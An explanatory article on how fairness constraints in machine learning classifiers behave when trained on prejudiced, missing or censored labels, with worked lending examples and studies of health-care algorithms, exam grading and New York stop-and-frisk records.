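# Fairness constraints trained on prejudiced labels: the disparity they leave and whether proxy groups can remove it

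## How a classifier can pass a fairness test and still be unfair

A classifier is a program that sorts people into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve and those to reject. A fairness constraint is a rule that makes the classifier treat groups of people alike by some measure. Many such rules compare the classifier's decisions with records of people's outcomes, without checking that the records are accurate.

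Suppose a lender wants creditworthy applicants from two groups to have the same chance of a loan. It trains a model on old files in which loan officers recorded whether each applicant was creditworthy, and adjusts the model until it accepts 80% of the applicants recorded as creditworthy in each group. But the officers were prejudiced against one group and recorded some of its creditworthy applicants as uncreditworthy. The 80% figure leaves these applicants out, and the model may be rejecting most of them.

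A dispute in Massachusetts came close to this. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million over allegations that its AI models disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants (ABA Banking Journal, *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that Earnest had trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" and had failed to test them for disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on one group. The settlement is not an admission of any of this. A lender can compare approval rates between groups without knowing who is creditworthy. But to check whether equally creditworthy people fared equally, it needs a record of creditworthiness, and if that record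 consists of old human decisions, whatever was wrong with those decisions also distorts the check.

### True outcomes and recorded labels

The lender wants to predict whether an applicant would repay. This true outcome, Y, is 1 for a person who would repay (or is qualified for a job, or will not reoffend) and 0 for everyone else. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. Often nobody observes Y, so the training data instead holds a recorded label, Ỹ, which may be wrong. Ŷ is the classifier's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for acceptance, and G is the person's group.

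Two rates describe how a classifier treats a group g. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), is the share of the group's truly positive people whom the classifier accepts. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), is the share of its truly negative people whom the classifier accepts. Replacing the true label Y with the recorded label Ỹ gives the recorded true and false positive rates, which are the only versions a developer can calculate from the training data alone.

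Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the second and third of these constraints as alternatives to the first:

- Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). It uses no labels.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

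Hardt and colleagues made two objections to demographic parity, both of which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised earlier. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit a perfect predictor because they compare people who have the same outcome, but this requires knowing the outcome. Hardt and colleagues close by warning that the measurement of the target variable "might in itself be unreliable or biased."

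When it is, a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity with respect to Ỹ and violate it with respect to Y. Residual unfairness is the group disparity, measured on true outcomes in the population where the classifier is in use, that remains after the classifier has met a constraint on the training data. For equal opportunity it is the difference

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

for a classifier whose recorded true positive rates are equal. A positive value means that qualified members of B still fare worse than qualified members of A. The term comes from Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, who studied censored data, in which past decisions determined whose outcomes anyone recorded at all. Trying harder to meet the constraint does not necessarily help. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that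 when a predictor fills in the missing outcomes, an algorithm optimizing for fairness on the completed data may reduce the observed disparity without improving the true one.

### How developers enforce a constraint

Many classifiers give each person a score, higher for people more likely to be positive, and then accept everyone above a threshold. Hardt and colleagues keep the score but give each group its own threshold. For equal opportunity, the developer calculates what share of each group's labeled positives score above every possible threshold. The developer then picks a target rate, such as 0.8, and gives each group the threshold that 80% of its labeled positives score above. Finally, the developer tries other target rates and chooses the set of thresholds whose mistakes produce the lowest total loss.

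Equalized odds is harder to reach, because a single threshold per group has to match two rates across groups, and there may be no useful pair of thresholds that matches both. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. The lender sets two thresholds for a group, accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one and accepts people in between with a fixed probability.

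They tested the constraints on a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. The outcome was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and the hypothetical lender broke even at scores where 82% of people did not default. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. All these figures assume that the default records are correct, which is a safer assumption for missed payments, which a creditor can date, than for an officer's opinion that somebody is a bad risk.

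The alternative is to build the constraint into training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the classifier with the lowest error among those that satisfy the constraint, and they set up the search as a game between two players. The first player picks a classifier to minimize

error + Σₖ λₖ × (violation of constraint k),

where each λₖ is a penalty. The second player raises the penalties on the constraints that the classifier violates. Each move by the first player amounts to an ordinary training run in which some examples carry more weight than others, and the end product is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. This method needs everyone's group in the training data but does not need it at the moment of decision. Group-specific thresholds need it for every new applicant.

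Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained and evaluated 11,000 models to compare fairness methods. For each task, they took the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and adjusted its thresholds by group. The result matched or beat every method they tested that altered the training data or the training procedure. However, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) found across eight evaluations that threshold adjustment generally reduced large disparities but introduced some disparity in the agricultural evaluation, where there had been little.

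When labels are prejudiced, the choice between adjusting thresholds and adding penalties during training is secondary, because both methods calculate the true positive rate from those labels. Errors in the labels therefore carry over into either the thresholds or the penalties.

Both also assume that the developer knows who belongs to which group, but lenders often don't. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform. The law forbids lenders to collect applicants' protected characteristics, so the platform estimated race from surname and place of residence, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). A person's group, when estimated from other information like this, is called a proxy group. Coots and colleagues also point out that including race and gender in the lender's risk model would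 correct its errors about Black borrowers and women, but would violate fair lending law. Separate thresholds by race would presumably violate it too.

The word "proxy" has a second meaning in this field. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any feature that correlates with group membership and can therefore let a model infer the group without receiving it as an input. A proxy group, by contrast, is one the developer constructs to measure or enforce fairness.

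### A running example

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in each group are qualified, so both base rates are 0.5. The best classifier the available features allow accepts 500 people in each group, 400 of whom are qualified. In each group, it rejects 100 qualified people and accepts 100 unqualified ones, so its true positive rate is 400/500 = 0.8 and its false positive rate is 100/500 = 0.2. This classifier satisfies all three constraints when judged by true outcomes.

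The numbers fit a model from *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019). It assumes that the best classifier accepts the same share p of each group and that a person's true outcome contradicts its decision with the same probability η in both. The base rate in each group is then p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η, which is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 when p = 1/2 and η = 0.2. Blum and Stangl allow that equal base rates, a strong assumption, may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it for others, such as certain alleged crimes that occur at similar rates across groups but lead to widely different arrest rates.

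Now let the labels go wrong, in one of two ways.

In the missed positives case, the people who write the labels mark 200 of group B's 500 qualified people as "unqualified." All other labels are correct. Blum and Stangl call this labeling bias and have in mind something like a hiring manager who scores one group's résumés too low.

In the lenient labels case, the labelers wrongly label 125 of group A's 500 unqualified people "qualified." All other labels are again correct. Blum and Stangl's model excludes this case because they assume group A's data is accurate.

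| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly qualified | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted by the best classifier | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted and truly qualified | 400 | 400 |
| Labeled qualified, missed positives case | 500 | 300 |
| Labeled qualified, lenient labels case | 625 | 500 |

Each group has two label error rates, the probability that a true positive gets a negative label and the probability that a true negative gets a positive one. In the missed positives case, group B's first rate is 200/500 = 0.4. In the lenient labels case, group A's second rate is 125/500 = 0.25. All other rates are zero.

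In both cases the errors are unrelated to features. The 200 mislabeled people are a random draw from B's 500, so a qualified person with an excellent file is as likely to be mislabeled as one with a thin file.

Real prejudice can be leniency toward one group or harshness toward another. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, gave 720 loan officers in Egypt old loan applications under randomly assigned male or female names. The officers approved 75.2% of the applications with male names and 70.8% of those with female names. Jung also knew how each loan had ended. A male name raised the approval rate by 14.7% among loans that later defaulted, but by only 1.2% among loans that were repaid. Training a model on these approvals would be much like the lenient labels case, with men as group A.

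The same experiment gives reason to doubt the assumption about features. A male name raised approvals by 16.8% for applicants with credit scores of 700 or below and by 0.8% for those with higher scores. It raised them by 21.6% for applicants with a history of late repayment and by 3.4% for those without one. Credit score and repayment history were both on the application, so officers could see them and a model could use them. A correction designed for random errors may not work when the errors are concentrated among weaker applications.

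When no constraint is in place, labeling a disadvantaged group's positives as negative can greatly widen the gap in true positive rates. Ceccon and colleagues changed some of these labels in the training data of standard datasets and measured the gap against the original labels. In a dataset on income, with gender as the group, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when they changed a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and to 0.55 when they changed them all. For chest X-rays, again by gender, it rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and then to 0.48. In two other datasets, one on recidivism and one on employment, the gap never changed significantly. The other features in those datasets were weak predictors of a person's group, which made it harder for a model to learn a harsher rule for the disadvantaged group.

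### Two faults

To run an equal opportunity test, a developer needs to know whether each person is truly positive and which group they belong to. The label may be wrong, or it may be missing, as when a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The group may also be unknown, leaving the developer with only a proxy group. In the running example, labels are wrong but everyone's group is on file. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited has partial information on both, with repayment data only for the loans it made and race only as a set of probabilities.

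The second fault is often easier to work on, because group membership can be estimated from the names and addresses on an application form. True outcomes are harder to obtain, and for a rejected applicant they may not exist. Group membership also matters to the first fault, because prejudiced labels err at different rates in different groups, and a correction that ignores the groups cannot undo that. But knowing who belongs to group B does not show which of its members were labeled wrongly. It is therefore unclear whether repairing or estimating group membership can reduce the unfairness that wrong labels cause.

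## Finding out how the recorded labels differ from the true outcomes

A developer who distrusts the labels has to find out what is wrong with them before choosing a correction, because the right correction for one fault can make another worse. In both versions of the running example, labelers call more people qualified in group A than in group B. Changing 200 of B's labels from "unqualified" to "qualified" could repair the data in the missed positives case, but it would add 200 errors in the lenient labels case, where B's labels are already correct.

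Fairness papers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias, according to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which applies fairness methods to production systems.

### Five kinds of fault

Outcomes may be missing because of a past decision. Loan records lack them for applicants the lender refused, and stop-and-frisk records lack them for people the police never stopped. The gap is easy to spot when the outcome column is empty. It is harder to see when a dataset uses the lender's decision as the label, because every refused applicant then counts as a bad risk, including those who would have repaid.

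A label can also mark a true positive as negative, as when a sick person who was never diagnosed is recorded as healthy. (In medical data the positive outcome is usually the presence of a condition, since a positive prediction leads to treatment.) Ceccon and colleagues attribute underdiagnosis to substandard care and to barriers that keep vulnerable people from getting any care.

Lenient graders make the opposite error, marking a true negative as positive. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, asked people to estimate how high school students had done on an exam. Among students who had failed, 25% of the girls received a passing label, against 9% of the boys. With arrest records, the direction of an error depends on which outcome counts as positive. Here, "will not reoffend" is positive, so an offense that the police never discover turns a true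 negative into a recorded positive, and a wrongful arrest turns a true positive into a recorded negative. Many recidivism datasets define reoffending as positive, which reverses the direction of both errors.

Errors in either direction may depend on a person's features as well as their group. Of the 856 students in the exam data, 19% had passed but carried a failing label. Lenders (2024) found in her doctoral thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, that this share rose to 35% both among students who studied for less than two hours and among those who drank very heavily. Among the heavy drinkers, the share was slightly higher for girls (37%) than for boys (34%), but most of the heavy drinkers were boys, so part of what looks like prejudice against boys was prejudice against drinkers. A correction that used one error rate for all boys would correct too much for studious boys and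 too little for girls who drink heavily.

Finally, the labels may be accurate records of the wrong thing.

### Health spending in place of health need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, aiming to find those with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sick people cost more to treat. It did not use race as an input.

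Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a hospital where patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the program automatically. They found that at this score Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include trouble getting to a doctor, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

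Checking the algorithm against its own label, spending, would have revealed almost no disparity. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and costs were also close among the patients with the highest scores. Because the algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups, it underestimated how sick Black patients were.

To see how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

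They also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Doctors made many of the final enrollment decisions but did little to offset the problem. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores.

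The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any fairness constraint.

The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect because it misses undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the real gap in need is larger than the measured one. Like the diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score, with more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia.

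### Why the recorded data is usually not enough

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because they had health records to set beside the spending. A developer with only one set of labels usually cannot. Take all the members of group B whose files look the same, and suppose that 70% of them are qualified. In the missed positives case labelers overlook 40% of qualified people, so 42% of these applicants carry the label "qualified." The data would look exactly the same if 42% were qualified and every label were correct. In symbols, if e is the rate at which labelers miss true positives, then for any file x

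P(Ỹ = 1 | x, G = B) = (1 − e) × P(Y = 1 | x, G = B).

We can estimate the product on the right from the data, but not either factor separately. More data of the same kind doesn't help separate them, because it only makes the estimate of the product more precise.

An assumption can supply the missing information, but only if it is correct. Suppose the developer assumes that the base rates are equal and that group A's labels are accurate. In the missed positives case, this gives e = 1 − 300/500 = 0.4, which is correct. In the lenient labels case, the same calculation gives e = 1 − 500/625 = 0.2, although no member of B was mislabeled.

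Jiang and Nachum (2019) point out in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that the relationship between true and biased labels is usually unknown, and that a model can hardly recover the true labels without further assumptions. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) shows that when arrest stands in for offending, the data are generally consistent with the undetected offenders all being people with the highest risk scores, or all being people with the lowest.

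### Evidence from outside the labels

The most direct evidence comes from having an expert carefully relabel a random sample without knowing the original labels. In the missed positives case, about 50 of 100 people sampled from group B will turn out to be qualified, and about 20 of those 50 will carry the label "unqualified." The estimated error rate, meaning the share of qualified people who are mislabeled, is therefore 20/50 = 0.4. The 95% margin of error is wide, roughly ±0.14, and halving it takes a sample of 400 people. The sample must come from the whole group to estimate this rate. Relabeling only B's 700 "unqualified" people would show that 200 of them, or 29%, were qualified, which is a useful measure of how often an "unqualified" label is wrong but a different rate.

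With a large enough sample, the developer can also detect errors that depend on features by comparing error rates between strong and weak files. But reexamining a file cannot show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and an expert who shares the original labelers' prejudice will repeat their mistakes.

Checking the labels against a second outcome measure avoids relying on the expert's opinion. This method revealed the gap between health spending and health need, and Jung used it to check the Egyptian officers' approvals against loan repayments.

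Surveys can also show how recorded labels differ from true outcomes across a whole population. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, even though police arrest Black Americans for drug offenses more than twice as often. Such a comparison can show that the records err more for one group, but not which individuals have the wrong label.

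When cases are assigned to decision-makers at random, differences between their decisions can reveal errors in the labels. If one hiring manager calls half of group B's applicants qualified and another calls a tenth of them qualified, the applicants cannot explain the difference, and at least one manager is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because both managers may hold the same prejudice. Differences between decision-makers are especially useful when outcomes are missing. A lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict colleague would have refused, and their repayments suggest how the applicants the strict officer refused might have repaid.

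### Auditing labels without clean ones

Developers often have none of this evidence. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested how much an audit can find using only the suspect labels. In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, and the label, called a mask, outlines the correct area.

One experiment used 30,000 photographs of faces, with masks as the labels. The researchers shrank a chosen share of the women's masks and left the men's unchanged. They scored a model by dividing the area shared by its outline and the mask by the total area the two covered, then compared the scores for men and women. When they raised the share of shrunken masks from 50% to 75%, the gap measured on the biased masks fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, but the true gap, measured on the original masks, grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. The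 model had probably learned to draw women's outlines too small, which brought them closer to the biased masks and further from the real shapes. A developer with only the biased masks would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

The audit uses confident learning. Parikh and colleagues split the images into five parts and trained the model on four of them at a time, so that they never checked a label with a model trained on it. They flagged a pixel as a suspected error if the model put it in a different class from its label, with a probability at least as high as the model's average for pixels labeled with that class. They then compared the number of flagged pixels between groups and checked whether the masks were too large or too small.

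On the face images, the audit worked while the bias was moderate. The suspected error rate stayed around 3% for men, but for women it rose from 3.1% with no shrunken masks to 9.3% when a quarter of their masks were shrunken and 15.0% when half were. The audit also correctly indicated that the masks were too small. When all the women's masks were shrunken, both signals weakened because the model had learned to reproduce the shrunken masks.

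The results were also hard to interpret on images of skin lesions. Before the researchers changed any labels, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. The difference could come from poor outlines on darker skin or from lesion edges that are harder to see. The audit is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but it does not estimate the label error rates. Ceccon and colleagues also propose ways to detect label bias without outside data, but any such method has to assume something about how true outcomes relate to features, for the reason given above.

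Parikh and colleagues also tried fairness constraints. When half of the women's masks were shrunken, the true gap was 5.5% with no constraint, 5.6% under demographic parity and 5.7% under equalized odds, which they had to apply using rates calculated from the biased masks. On the skin lesions, constraints cut the gap from 19.6% to between 13% and 14%, but average accuracy fell by about two points.

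The researchers' own method learns each group's style of outline and then draws every outline in the style of the group with cleaner labels. It reduced the gap to 0.5% on the faces and to 6% or 7% on the skin lesions. But someone must first establish which group has the cleaner labels, and if no group's labels are cleaner, the method can reproduce the bias.

### Fairness methods tested against better labels

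Testing a fairness method on real prejudice requires a dataset with both prejudiced and better labels for the same people, and such datasets are rare. Lenders and Calders made theirs from existing records of 856 students, half of them girls, using whether each student passed an exam as the better label. To get the prejudiced labels, they recruited people online, showed each of them eight student profiles with details such as sex, study time and drinking, and asked for a ranking and a predicted grade. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. In a pilot study that changed only the sex on a profile, some profiles received lower grades when they were presented as boys' profiles.

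The error rates depend on how one turns these answers into labels. For the version they used in testing, Lenders and Calders gave the two lowest-ranked students in each set a fail and the two highest a pass. Of the students who had passed, this wrongly failed 15% of the girls and 30% of the boys. When they instead applied the pass mark to the predicted grades, those figures were 12% and 23%, and the share of failing students who received a pass rose to 84% for girls and 54% for boys. The prejudice ran in the same direction both times, but a correction based on one set of error rates would be badly wrong for the other set of labels.

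They trained models on the prejudiced labels with four fairness methods and tested them on students whom the models had not seen. The goal for the two methods that act during training was demographic parity. Lenders reports the following results, judged by the real exam results:

- "Massaging," which changes some training labels, brought the pass rates of boys and girls closer together but made the predictions less accurate than doing nothing.
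- Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach did the same, though its effect varied with the type of model.
- Situation testing, which looks for people whom labelers treated worse than similar people in the other group, gave good results with one type of model and weaker results with others.
- A fourth method, meta-fair learning, was acceptably accurate but left a relatively large gap.

Massaging and the reductions approach had looked effective when judged by the prejudiced labels. Lenders calls the result "window dressing" because more boys received a pass, but not necessarily the boys who had earned one.

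Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, ran a larger comparison of fairness methods on the same data. They too found that methods with a better balance of fairness and accuracy on the prejudiced labels did worse when measured against the real exam results. More encouragingly, fairness and accuracy rose together when measured against the exam results, whereas more fairness meant less accuracy, as usual, when measured against the prejudiced labels.

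Both studies rest on one small dataset and on the assumption that the exam grades are fair. Lenders defends this assumption on the grounds that every student sat the exam, teachers usually grade with a fixed scheme, and girls' and boys' pass rates differ by only 3.5 percentage points. The similar pass rates are weak support, since biased grading could also produce them. Her test compared boys' and girls' pass rates rather than their true positive rates, so it does not measure residual unfairness directly. The test does show that a method's score on prejudiced labels is a poor guide to choosing a method.

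The choice of correction depends on the fault:

| Kind of fault | How to detect it | Which correction applies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome missing because of a past decision | Look for people without outcomes; compare lenient and strict decision-makers | Reweight the known outcomes or estimate the missing ones; failing that, bound the disparity |
| True positive recorded as negative | Label a random sample again; compare records with surveys | Train with estimated label error rates |
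| True negative recorded as positive | Label a random sample again; check later outcomes, such as defaults | Train with estimated label error rates |
| Errors that depend on features | Compare error rates across features in the relabeled sample | Estimate separate rates if the sample is large enough; otherwise bound the disparity or collect new labels |
| Target measures something else | Compare it with a second outcome measure | Replace the label |

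## Correcting for outcomes that past decisions kept out of the data

A lender finds out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan, so its repayment records leave out everyone it refused. Kallus and Zhou studied censored data of this kind. In their model, every outcome in the training data is correct, unlike in the missed positives and lenient labels cases, and the unfairness comes entirely from who is missing from the data.

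The problem also arises outside lending. Unless a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court doesn't learn whether that person would flee. A child welfare agency sees outcomes only for the cases its caseworkers chose to take on.

### A lender with accurate records

In the running example, the best classifier accepts 500 people in each group, of whom 400 are qualified, and rejects 500, of whom 100 are qualified. We call the files it accepts strong and the others weak. Suppose the lender used to give loans to everyone in group A, but in group B only to those with strong files and a random half of those with weak files.

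| | People | Truly qualified | Received a loan | Known to be qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong files | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Group A, weak files | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Group B, strong files | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Group B, weak files | 500 | 100 | 250 | 50 |

On these records, the best classifier has a true positive rate of 400/500 = 0.8 for group A and 400/450 = 0.89 for group B. It seems to favor B, although it treats the groups identically. To bring B's rate down to 0.8, a developer accepts only 90% of B's strong files, which gives 360/450 = 0.8. But B has 500 qualified people, so its actual true positive rate falls from 400/500 = 0.8 to 360/500 = 0.72. Enforcing the constraint on accurate records has created a disparity of 0.08 where there was none.

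### Calculating the gap that remains

Kallus and Zhou compare the training population, whose outcomes are known, with the target population, which is everyone the classifier will be used on. They define the inequity of opportunity in either population as group A's true positive rate minus group B's. Enforcing equal opportunity makes this difference zero in the training population, and the difference that remains in the target population is the residual unfairness.

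Suppose the classifier accepts people in group A who score above t_A and people in group B who score above t_B. Let F_g(t) be the share of group g's qualified people in the training population who score t or lower, and H_g(t) the same share in the target population. Both are false negative rates, the shares of qualified people whom a threshold of t would reject. The group's shift is the difference between them:

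Δ_g(t) = F_g(t) − H_g(t).

The true positive rate in the target population is 1 − H_g(t_g), so the residual unfairness is

[1 − H_A(t_A)] − [1 − H_B(t_B)] = H_B(t_B) − H_A(t_A).

Equal opportunity on the training data means that F_A(t_A) = F_B(t_B). We can therefore add F_A(t_A) and subtract F_B(t_B) without changing the total, which gives

residual unfairness = Δ_A(t_A) − Δ_B(t_B).

This is Kallus and Zhou's Proposition 1. In the example, both groups have a recorded false negative rate of 0.2, but the real rates are 0.2 for A and 0.28 for B. Censoring shifted the recorded rate by 0 for A and −0.08 for B, which leaves a real gap of 0.08. If it had shifted both groups' rates equally at their thresholds, there would be no gap.

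If the lender based its past decisions only on features in the data, applicants with identical files would repay at the same rate whether or not they got a loan. A model trained only on borrowers can then correctly estimate every applicant's chance of repaying. The thresholds are still wrong, because the developer sets them by counting qualified people, and the data leave out qualified people who were refused loans.

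### The benefit of the doubt

When a lender gives a group the benefit of the doubt by lending to members with low scores, some of them repay, and their records show that qualified people in this group can have low scores. If the lender requires higher scores from group B, B's low-scoring qualified people never enter the data, and those who do enter have unusually high scores. A developer who tries to set a threshold that 80% of B's qualified people can pass, using only those in the data, will then set it too high, and fewer than 80% of all qualified people in B will pass. Kallus and Zhou call this difference in treatment "disparate benefit of the doubt" and prove that it disadvantages the same group again.

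Under the strong condition, the lender approved so many low-scoring applicants from group A that A's qualified borrowers score lower overall than A's qualified applicants, while B's qualified borrowers score higher overall than B's qualified applicants. "Lower overall" means that at every threshold, the share of borrowers who fall below it is at least as large as the share of applicants who do. A's shift is then never negative and B's is never positive, so no equal opportunity classifier can leave A worse off than B, and at least one leaves B strictly worse off (Proposition 2). If the score distributions differ at every threshold between 0 and 1, every equal opportunity classifier leaves B worse off, except those that accept everybody or nobody (Proposition 3).

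Few lenders that want to be repaid behave this way. They prefer high scores in both groups, so each group's borrowers score higher than its applicants. The weak condition allows this and requires only that the effect be larger in B. If every value of Δ_A exceeds every value of Δ_B over some range of thresholds, any equal opportunity classifier with both thresholds in that range leaves B worse off (Proposition 4). When A's qualified borrowers also score higher overall than B's, A's threshold is always at least as high as B's, so Δ_A needs to exceed Δ_B only for pairs of thresholds in that order (Proposition 5).

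A simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group, illustrates the weak condition. Each applicant has two features, the number of bank accounts (x₁) and the number of delinquent payments (x₂), both rescaled. The averages of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 in the advantaged group and 0 and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The chance of repaying is σ(x₁ − x₂) in the advantaged group and σ(1.25x₁ − x₂) in the disadvantaged group, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The past lender approved each applicant with a probability equal to that person's chance of repaying.

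In this example, any equal opportunity classifier with a recorded true positive rate between 0.58 and 0.95 has a lower actual rate for the disadvantaged group than for the advantaged group. Whatever threshold the developer picks for the advantaged group, the matching threshold for the disadvantaged group is higher with the censored data than with the full data. This happens even though the past lender was not obviously bigoted and gave people with the same chance of repaying the same chance of a loan. The disadvantaged group had more members with low scores, so the lender's caution kept more of that group's qualified members out of the data.

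Which group the constraint harms depends on which feature drove the past decisions. Kallus and Zhou split records of credit card holders at the median age, about 32. When they removed the tenth with the lowest incomes, enforcing equal opportunity on the remaining data left younger people worse off over a wide range of thresholds. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, older people were worse off. A developer who knows only that poorer customers are missing cannot tell which group the constraint will hurt.

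The number of people missing from the data also does not matter by itself. If the lender had given loans to a random half of group B, the records would show 200 qualified borrowers with strong files and 50 with weak ones, and the best classifier's recorded true positive rate would be 200/250 = 0.8, which is correct. Kallus and Zhou prove in general that censoring by group alone leaves no residual unfairness (Proposition 7). Blum and Stangl's under-representation model, in which qualified members of B go missing at random, is closely related.

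The same results hold for true negatives, where the corresponding harm is "disparate suspicion," or harsher scrutiny of truly negative people in one group. Either problem is enough to make a classifier violate equalized odds in the target population even though it satisfies equalized odds on the training data.

### Reweighting the known outcomes

Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to count some borrowers more than once. Each borrower with features x in group g gets the weight

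p(x, g) = P(in target population | x, g) / P(in training data | x, g).

When the target population is everyone who applies, the numerator is 1, so each borrower's weight is one divided by their chance of getting a loan. In the example, all borrowers in group A and those in group B with strong files have a weight of 1. Borrowers in B with weak files had a one-in-two chance of a loan, so each has a weight of 2 and counts for both themselves and one refused applicant from B with a weak file.

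The developer then calculates each group's true positive rate from weights instead of head counts (Proposition 6):

true positive rate = total weight of the qualified people the classifier accepts / total weight of all qualified people.

For the classifier that accepted 90% of B's strong files, this gives (360 × 1)/(400 × 1 + 50 × 2) = 360/500 = 0.72, the true figure. The developer can now see the gap and remove it by accepting all of B's strong files, which raises the rate to 400/500 = 0.8. Equalized odds works the same way, with a second calculation for unqualified people. The weights only have to be right relative to one another within each group, because any factor common to all of a group's weights cancels out.

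There are two ways to get the weights. A lender that keeps its refused applications can train an ordinary classifier to predict who got a loan, then weight each approved applicant by one divided by the predicted probability. An agency with no files on the people it passed over needs a separate dataset describing the target population, but this dataset doesn't have to include outcomes. The agency estimates how common each combination of features and group is in that dataset and in the training data, then divides the first estimate by the second.

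The weights also determine whether the recorded true positive rate is too high or too low. The rate in the target population is lower than the recorded one exactly when the qualified people the classifier rejects have a higher average weight than the qualified people it accepts (Proposition 8). In the example, the adjusted classifier rejects 90 known qualified members of B, with an average weight of 1.56, and accepts 360, with an average weight of 1, so the recorded rate is too high.

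### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou applied the method to New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk program, under which police officers stopped people on the street and sometimes searched them. Officers stopped about 600,000 people in 2011, and around 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. Officers had to file a report on each stop, but there are no reports on the people they didn't stop.

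Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected weapon possession to estimate the probability that a search would find no weapon. The positive outcome is innocence, so a false negative is an innocent person whom the model targets. The features included the precinct, the person's sex and 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion. Other researchers had proposed using such a model to double-check an officer's choice of whom to search. Kallus and Zhou instead imagined the police using it to choose whom to stop, and adjusted its thresholds to make it fair by race, as measured in the stop records.

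To estimate what would happen across the city, they took the number of residents of each race in each precinct from the 2010 American Community Survey. They gave each stop a weight, capped at 10, equal to its race-and-precinct group's share of the city's population divided by that group's share of the stops.

Share of innocent people wrongly targeted:

| | Equal opportunity, stop records | Equal opportunity, city estimate | Equalized odds, stop records | Equalized odds, city estimate |
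|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

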